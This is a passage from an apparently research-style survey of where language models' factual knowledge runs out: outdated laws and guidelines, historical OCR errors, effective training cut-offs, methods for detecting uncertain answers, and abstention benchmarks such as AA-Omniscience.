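Old records may be missing from training data or hard to read in it, because they never reached the web or reached it only as bad scans. A rule that changed recently may be well covered, but mostly in its old version, which people had years longer to copy and explain. Some of the wrong Medicaid limits in Feng's test had been correct a few years earlier.

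### Knowledge of past societies

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the Seshat Global History Databank, a record of what scholars know about more than 600 past societies. Each question named a society and a period and asked whether something, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The "inferred" answers apply where direct evidence is thin or lacking.

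"Present" was the right answer to 47% of the roughly 36,000 questions, so a model could do fairly well by always choosing it. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose right answer is $k$, and $c_k$ is how many of those the model got right. Always choosing "present" scores 25%, the same as random guessing. The models scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). When the only possible answers were "present" and "absent", they scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had trouble with more than judging how direct the evidence was.

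GPT-4 Turbo's scores only partly follow the amount of text about a place or period, which is greatest for Europe and recent centuries. The model did badly on Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%), but it did better on Latin America (49.2%) than on Europe (44.4%). It scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and only 38.7% on the period after 1500 CE.

The questions about early societies may be easier to guess. A model that has learned nothing about a particular Neolithic village can still work out that the village had no cavalry or written laws. By 1500 some societies had these things and others didn't, so the model needs to know about the particular society. The results by period are therefore poor evidence of how well the training data covers each period.

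All seven models are now old, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which publishes answers to individual questions, still covers only seven. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found no systematic tests of reasoning models such as o3 on historical tasks. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) did test newer models, on material about the Chinese imperial examinations. They were competitive with historians at historical reasoning, but at explaining terms and answering factual questions they were far behind historians who could use reference works. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores are much lower on global history than on Western history. They are also lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, so some of the high scores on history exams probably come from the multiple-choice format.

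### Letters from the wrong century

Badhe and colleagues use the term "Forgotten Past" for history that people rarely discuss online, and note that some communities' records were digitised late or unevenly. Digitisation doesn't always produce usable text. Many libraries scanned their collections years or decades ago with software that had difficulty reading worn type and faded ink, according to *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026). As a result, a corpus can contain a whole newspaper archive in which many of the names are garbled.

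Language models that accept images can now do this transcription much better, but they make a different kind of mistake. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the second half of the 18th century. Nobody had published transcriptions of these pages, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Peter the Great had introduced a simpler typeface early in that century, and printers using it had dropped several medieval letters by the time these books were printed.

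Several models put the abandoned letters back, although one might expect them to modernise the spelling. GPT-4o restored old letters in 59% of its files, for instance by writing omega in prepositions and prefixes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 rarely did this.

Levchenko attributes the errors to training data that mixes Russian from many periods without labelling it, so that a model treats a rare letter as a sign of "old text" in general. Even the Russian National Corpus often prints 18th-century works in the spelling introduced in 1918, so a model may have seen an author's words many times but hardly ever in their original letters. The explanation is plausible, but Levchenko couldn't inspect the training data, and blurred type may have caused some of the errors.

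The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 3.4% of characters wrong, while Tesseract, a traditional transcription program, got 21.6% wrong on a sample of the same pages. But Tesseract's errors are often obvious, whereas a mistaken omega in an old Russian book looks authentic, and a historian who studies spelling could easily take it for evidence.

Asking a model to correct an existing transcription can make it worse. Levchenko found that this happened whenever the model had only the text and not the image. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that a model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", and attributes the error to the scarcity of Latin and archaic terms in training data. If libraries publish such errors, later models may learn from them.

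Old language causes errors even when the transcription is good. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave models the full text of Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each one overruled. GPT-5 was right for 82% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. The older group had just 17 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Still, a model can fail on an old case for reasons other than missing text, which may partly explain the higher error rates that Dahl and colleagues found for the oldest decisions.

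### Effective cut-off dates

Developers usually state a cut-off date for a model's training data, but the model's knowledge of a subject can be years older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this with open models in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best.

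Their measure was perplexity. For a passage of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity, so the month with the lowest average is the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

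The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet its effective cut-off was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of the copies of these Wikipedia pages predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, because even a new crawl picks up many old copies of pages from other sites. The developers' software for removing duplicates had missed many copies that differed only slightly. Such software can also delete distinct texts, like Port Ellery's ordinance.

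Models trained on The Pile did much better. Their effective cut-off was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The Pile includes this copy three times, alongside relatively little text from Common Crawl. One of these models was also trained without the repeats, and that version had an earlier effective cut-off. This is fairly good evidence that the balance of old and new copies matters, and that developers can shift that balance by repeating the current version.

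All these models are small and old by now, and perplexity measures how familiar a page's wording is, not whether the model would state its facts correctly. The gap also didn't appear for New York Times articles, for which the effective cut-off matched the end of the training data. Statutes and clinical guidelines are more like Wikipedia pages, which change and leave old copies behind, than news articles, which usually stay as they were published.

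### How an old rule can win

Suppose Port Ellery cut its deposit limit from 30 days to 21 in March, two months before the crawl for a model's training data ended. Over the previous ten years, people had posted 380 pages that gave the town's limit as 30 days. By May, another 20 pages gave the new limit, and the training data contains all 400 pages.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "30" in such a sentence, and $1-q$ the probability that it gives to "21". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over these pages,

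$$L(q)=-\frac{380}{400}\ln q-\frac{20}{400}\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.95$. A model that learned these pages perfectly would therefore be 95% confident in the old rule. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would tell every tenant "30 days".

Even the 90% confidence threshold that made the model abstain in the example with 50 neighbouring towns wouldn't make it abstain here. If people kept posting 38 pages a year, all giving the new limit, the new pages would take more than nine years to match the old ones in number.

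Real models do more than count pages. Many pages carry dates or mention that a rule has changed, and a model can learn to prefer the newer version. Researchers have begun to test whether models do this reliably.

### Tests on amended laws and replaced guidelines

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested the simplest case, in which the law changed after the training data ended. Its 115 questions are about German statutes amended after 1 November 2024 in ways that changed the answer. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

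Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion for 40% of the questions and never declined to answer, although it had been instructed to decline when it lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right for 24% and declined 22 times. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have done better than either model, as one would expect if the models were applying the old rules. Neither model got full marks for its legal reasoning on any question, though ChatGPT earned partial credit on some.

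In medicine, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified 721 points on which a new clinical guideline differed from an older one by the same organisation. Models were given multiple-choice questions on these points, with the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know" as options. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the models chose each option. The remaining answers were invalid.

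| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

When GPT-5 answered incorrectly, it chose the outdated answer 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong answers. GPT-5 had probably learned many of the old guidelines, though a model trained on neither version may also favor advice that was once standard because it sounds more plausible than the alternatives. The knowledge failures in MedFact also included outdated information.

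Accuracy fell steadily for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' stated cut-off dates. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because fewer people have cited them so far. That fits the idea of an effective cut-off, but the study didn't count any documents.

Outdated medical advice can also be unusually convincing. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may support an old cancer treatment with evidence that was valid when the treatment was standard. A doctor who checked the cited trial would find that it exists and supports the claim.

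### When the new rule wins too often

Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply a current law where an older one still governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but courts still apply those laws to many events from before the change. The models had to choose the right provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when an older law did.

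The models had retained information about the old laws. When shown a provision, they correctly identified which version of the law it came from 88% to 100% of the time. A hint about timing raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 24% to 42%. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from failing to use stored knowledge, so they would be a poor measure of training data coverage. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) found a similar preference for the newer rule in Korean law.

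These results seem to conflict with the Port Ellery example, where the model gives the old rule because more copies of it appear in the training data. One likely reason for the difference is the age of the change. The Civil Code was a major reform that lawyers had been writing about for years before developers trained these models, whereas Port Ellery's amendment was two months old. Models may also default to the current law, which is usually what people want. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing models with successively later cut-off dates on the same amendment, asking each about events before and after the change.

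If the model's accuracy depends on how long ago a rule changed, then just after the amendment it would wrongly give a Port Ellery tenant the old 30-day deadline for returning a deposit, instead of 21 days. Years later, it might wrongly apply the 21-day deadline to a dispute over a tenancy that ended under the old rule.

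## Ways to detect that a question lies beyond a model's knowledge

When a chatbot gives the Port Ellery tenant a wrong deadline, it usually words the answer just as it would a correct one. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for other signs of error. The table shows what the main methods examine and what access they require.

| Method | What it examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
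| Token probability | Probabilities of the words in the answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A percentage the model gives when asked | The model's text only |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among repeated answers | The model's text only |
| Probe | The model's internal numbers | The model's weights |
| Conformal prediction | A score from another method, plus questions with known answers | Depends on the score |
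| Boundary search | Uncertainty about many generated questions | Token probabilities |
| Corpus lookup | Mentions of the subject in training text | The corpus or a substitute |

Researchers usually compare such methods by AUROC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5.

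### Token probability and stated confidence

To score an answer by token probability, a program reads the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, a common score is

$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

which is 1 divided by the perplexity. If a model gives "30" a probability of 0.90 and "days" a probability of 0.98, the score is about 0.94.

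This score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, since a model that strongly favors one deadline may still divide its probability between "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month". It's also unavailable for some commercial models. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison in *Knowing When to Abstain* because the company doesn't provide their token probabilities.

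Users can ask any chatbot how confident it is in an answer. In one common version of this method, the model answers the question, then rereads the question and answer and gives its confidence as a percentage. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected such percentages from 33 leading models on 1,500 exam questions. The average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional subjects, the highest of six subject groups. So if one picked a right and a wrong answer from the same model at random, the wrong one would have an equal or higher percentage at least a quarter of the time, on average.

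Models' confidence percentages also tend to be too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers and found that they gave 120 of 167 wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, the share fell from 72% to about 50%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models usually gave wrong answers somewhat lower confidence than right ones, but that confidence was often still high. A user could compensate by distrusting answers below a high threshold, such as 95%, but only after checking how that model's percentages relate to its accuracy.

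### Semantic entropy

A model that is making up an answer may give a different one each time it is asked. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model asked the same question repeatedly sometimes named the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

Their method asks the same question ten times with some randomness in the answers. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "30 days" and "thirty days" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is

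$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. One can calculate $P(c)$ from token probabilities or simply use the share of the ten answers in the group. The simpler version did about as well and needs only the model's text.

Suppose five of the ten answers say "30 days", three say "14 days" and two say "45 days". Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.5\ln0.5+0.3\ln0.3+0.2\ln0.2)\approx1.03$$

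nats, the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give $\ln 10\approx2.30$ nats. Ten identical answers would give $-1\ln1=0$, which the method treats as the highest possible confidence.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Those models are now old, but *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) found a similar ranking for ten somewhat newer open models on 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy did best overall, and scores based on token probabilities did poorly.

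Testoni and Calixto's breakdown by question type is less encouraging. Semantic entropy was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the types where models made the most errors, such as questions about medical procedures. More accurate models didn't tend to have more informative semantic entropy either. The smallest model answered only about 51% of questions on obstetrics and gynaecology correctly, yet its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's.

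Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, and the method treated the model as uncertain because some answers gave the full date and others only the year. Questions with several correct answers cause the same problem, which *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tries to solve by combining the model's confidence in all the valid answers.

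Ten samples can also miss an alternative. If a model gives "21 days" a probability of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of ten answers will include it ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). *SENECA* (2026) adjusts the entropy estimate for answers that haven't yet appeared. More samples would also help, but each question would then take more computation.

For reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto tried a method that takes less computation because it needs only one answer. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the model's written reasoning, then trained a simple formula to use these counts to predict whether the answer was right. It performed almost as well as semantic entropy for both models they tested. However, it needs examples with known answers and the full reasoning text, which many commercial products don't show.

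### Errors that repeat every time

If a model gives the state's 30-day rule in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero, but the tenant still has the wrong deadline. In the earlier example of Port Ellery's amended ordinance, the model gave "30" a probability of 0.95, so this would happen about 60% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. They attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge, but a model that lacks a fact can also be consistently wrong because it repeats a common pattern, as with the tenant's "30 days".

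In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods catch such errors. They took questions that four open models had answered wrongly and generated 15 more answers to each. If all the answers had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

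| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The drop in the other methods is more informative because it does not follow from the definition. It suggests that these errors look more like correct answers even in the model's internal numbers.

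Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. As Tan and colleagues moved from small to large versions of Qwen and Llama, these errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, while errors that varied between samples became much less common. So as models improve, sampling may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

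*Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three open models each finance question eight times. Unanimous wrong answers made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. Since 82% of Qwen's answers were unanimous, almost a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. The questions came with extracts from company reports, so most of the errors were probably in reading or arithmetic. Feng's test of Medicaid limits, in which models often repeated the same wrong figure, is closer to the tenant's case.

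Agreement among answers can still be a good guide on average, as it was in Curran and colleagues' legal test, but post-training may make it less informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that agreement will match accuracy mainly in base models, which have not been post-trained. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of post-trained models' confident errors persisted when the researchers generated ten more answers. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. A measure of how the model spread the remaining probability over other tokens did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

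Another option is to use a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model and combined probes on both. On self-consistent errors, this raised the scores of probes trained on the same set of questions to 0.81–0.93. The method would probably help less with local law, where different models may all give the same wrong answer, such as "30 days".

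### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, or activations. To train one, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, save the activations and label each of its answers right or wrong. The trained probe then estimates the probability that the model's answer to a new question is wrong. Like the known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues studied, a probe requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use one on a closed commercial model.

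A probe can use a model's activations from before or after it answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained ten open models, and simple probes on them, to predict before each answer whether the model would be correct. The researchers chose this timing so that the score would reflect the model's knowledge rather than its ability to check an answer it had already given.

The main difficulty is that a probe may not work on subjects unlike those in its training examples. Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on self-consistent errors when the training questions came from the other set. Farquhar and colleagues' probes, which averaged 0.687, showed a similar decline. This is a serious problem for coverage gaps, since no one can label answers about Port Ellery without the town's code. A legal publisher could train a probe on towns whose codes it holds and use it on others,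 but no one seems to have tested whether that works.

It is also unclear how much a probe learns about the particular model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict which questions it and the other would get right. Neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own results, which suggests that such predictors mostly learn which questions are hard. But Kazei found that the activations of Llama 3.2 3B predicted its errors much better than the text of the question did, so the answer may depend on the model.

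### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a law firm has 99 multiple-choice questions about deposits and knows the right answers. For each question $x$ with right answer $y$, it calculates

$$s(x,y)=1-f(x)_y,$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The firm sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off, $\hat q$. For a new question, it keeps every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off:

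$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le\hat q\}.$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.85, the firm keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04, the set contains the first three, and the system can warn the user or abstain. If the set contains only one answer, the system treats it as a confident prediction.

The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge1-\alpha,$$

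where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, here 0.1. It holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model simply produces larger sets. The reason is that if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest.

The guarantee fails if new questions don't resemble the 99 used for calibration, for example if the firm calibrates on state law and then asks about town ordinances. Even when it holds, it applies only to the average across all questions. The sets could contain the right answer for 855 of 900 questions on state law but only 45 of 100 on local law, which is still 90% overall. If the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.88, the Port Ellery tenant gets a set containing only that wrong answer.

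Testoni and Calixto used scores based on 20 sampled answers to build answer sets for clinical questions from six common specialties, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets contained it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 answers. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, reached 90.1% with an average of 1.40 answers per set, but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama-3.1-70B was too confident. Its sets averaged only 1.08 answers and contained the right one 85.5% of the time, missing the target in every specialty.

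The standard procedure needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't have. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids this requirement by applying a conformal cut-off to an adjusted form of semantic entropy. But if a right answer and a repeated wrong one have the same entropy score, no cut-off can separate them.

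### Automated boundary search

The methods so far need someone to supply the question. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, instead search for questions on either side of a model's knowledge boundary. One model proposes a question on a chosen topic, and the model under test answers it. A program then calculates the entropy of the answer from its token probabilities,

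$$E=-\sum_{w}P(w)\log P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$. The search program earns a reward equal to the change in entropy from the previous answer, and over many rounds it learns which questions produce large changes.

Wang and Lu classify a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy is 40 or less, and beyond it if 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 answers fell in between. They also tested entropy on three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, averaging the success rates on the two kinds of question to get a score. Entropy scored between 66.6% and 70.2%, compared with 61.5% to 63.1% for the best alternative on each set.

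The search probably doesn't find gaps in training data very well, though. Its examples of questions "beyond" the boundary include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and one about the challenges telemedicine might face, which both have many reasonable answers. The score probably also depends on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token can't exceed about 11 nats, so a score near 200 must come from adding up many tokens. A wrong answer as short as "30 days" would therefore score low and count as known.

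Wang and Lu tested only three small, old models. Their method also needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial ones.

### Looking up the training text

One can also check whether the training text mentions the subject, instead of relying on the model's confidence. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large corpora, makes this fast. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the index. A program can find the first and last copy by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens.

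One could check the tenant's question by counting how often "Port Ellery" and "security deposit" appear together in the training data. If the count is zero, the system can warn the tenant no matter how confident the model is. This makes counting the only method here that could reliably catch a repeated "30 days". *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses such counts to decide when a model should look something up.

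The counts can mislead in both directions. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often diagnoses appear near symptoms, notes that infini-gram can only find two terms together if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. A search could therefore miss a long ordinance that names the town only at the top. It could also miss a page that uses a different term, such as "damage deposit". But the count would be above zero even if the corpus contained only the law firm's blog or an old version of the rule.

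Searching the training data is more reliable for confirming that a specific document is missing. For *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed texts that were not in the training data of the open OLMo-2 models. They chose 36 research papers, federal appeal court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' cut-off date, then used infini-gram to check that none was in the corpus. Outsiders can do this only for models with open training data.

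### Whether models can assess a whole field

A warning about one answer is different from a statement such as "I'm unreliable on municipal law", which could tell a lawyer not to use the model for that work at all. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, tested whether models can make accurate statements of this kind. They asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 exam subjects, and scored each model by

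$$1-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\bigl|\hat p(d)-p^*(d)\bigr|,$$

where $D$ is the set of subjects, $\hat p(d)$ is the model's estimate for subject $d$ and $p^*(d)$ is its actual accuracy.

Fourteen of the 18 models did better than guessing 50% for every subject. This is easy for strong models. GPT-5.5 was right 92.8% of the time, so it could have beaten that guess by claiming 90% for every subject. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its accuracy by 25. Even with this overall bias removed, GPT-5.5's estimates for individual subjects were off by an average of 10.6 points.

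Part of that error is noise, because each session had only 50 questions across 20 subjects, so a subject's "actual" accuracy often depended on two or three answers. A separate test measured how well the estimates predicted results on new questions. In just one of six setups, the models' estimates for each subject predicted these results better than the models' overall accuracy on earlier questions did.

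Other evidence suggests that models have little knowledge of their own strengths. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* found that a model's pattern of good and bad confidence judgements across subjects was unreliable, with a correlation of only 0.16 between two halves of the data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour on various evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour when they were given only a description of the evaluation, and 0.19 when they were given their past results. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their behaviour from the same past results with a correlation of 0.28.

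*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) found that some models can judge how much they learned about a narrow topic, in tests with up to eight documents per topic. It does not show whether they can do this for everything they learned in training. None of these studies tested a field as thinly covered as municipal law.

For now, a lawyer would learn more by testing the model on a random sample of questions and checking the answers against the town codes. If the model answered 30 of 50 correctly, its accuracy on such questions would probably be between about 46% and 74%.

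## How often current models admit that they do not know

Leading models now decline many specialist questions that they can't answer, but some do so far more often than others. The best public evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Each question has a short factual answer, the models can't look anything up, and wrong answers lose points.

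### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of the *AA-Omniscience* test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and maths. A program built on GPT-5 wrote questions with one short answer from facts in authoritative sources, and rewrote or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, many cases deal with "remoteness of damage" in contract law, so it narrowed a question about them to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program also tried the questions on leading models and used the results to keep the test hard.

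Only an expert would know most of the answers. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The correct answer is Faulkner County, but a reader who didn't know the case would have no reason to doubt the sample wrong answer, Polk County.

The model's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. It grades a response as not attempted if the response contains an admission of ignorance along with some possible answers. "I don't know, but it may be 30 days" would therefore not be marked incorrect, even if 30 days is wrong.

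If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

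Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes lowered most models' scores, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Two leading models

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

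Fable got 68% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got $68-46=22\%$ wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, which is $22/32$, or about 69%.

For Carbon, one can start from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is accuracy, $H$ the hallucination rate and $S$ the net score divided by 100, then $S=A-H(1-A)$, which gives

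$$A=\frac{S+H}{1+H}=\frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11}\approx0.59.$$

Carbon was therefore right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. The table compares the two models using rounded figures. The last row leaves out partly correct answers.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |

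The last row matters most to someone who has just received an answer. On questions like these, about one in four of Fable's answers would be wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Fable answers more questions correctly, but it also guesses much more often when it lacks the answer. A ranking by accuracy measures only how many questions a model answers correctly, which is a separate skill from admitting that it lacks an answer.

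Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts $k$, Fable scores $68-22k$ and Carbon about $58.6-4.6k$. Carbon scores higher when $k$ is above about 0.54, meaning that an error does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A penalty of 3 suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure. At that penalty, Fable would score 2 and Carbon about 45. Both models might have behaved differently if the instructions had stated such a penalty.

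Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. But it wasn't among the top three by net score, so it scored at most 46, which means its accuracy was below 50% by the same formula. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and no correct answers.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model learns something. Suppose a model like Fable gets 680 of 1,000 questions right, gets 220 wrong and declines 100. It then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined. It makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 68.8% to 71.0%, because the same 220 errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. So I put little weight on a low hallucination rate unless accuracy is reported with it.

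This quirk also affects the company's broader ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. The ten extra right answers would slightly lower the benchmark's contribution to this model's score, from 8.36 points to 8.35. Still, unlike most benchmarks, the index gives developers some credit when a model declines to guess.

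### A year of improvement

Models did far worse when the test first appeared in November 2025. Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 led with a score of 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Opus, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

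By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 40 on the same version, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The top score had risen by 35 points, more than a model could have gained by memorising the 600 published questions during training. Those questions made up a tenth of the test, so a model that had answered all of them wrongly and then memorised them would have gained 20 points.

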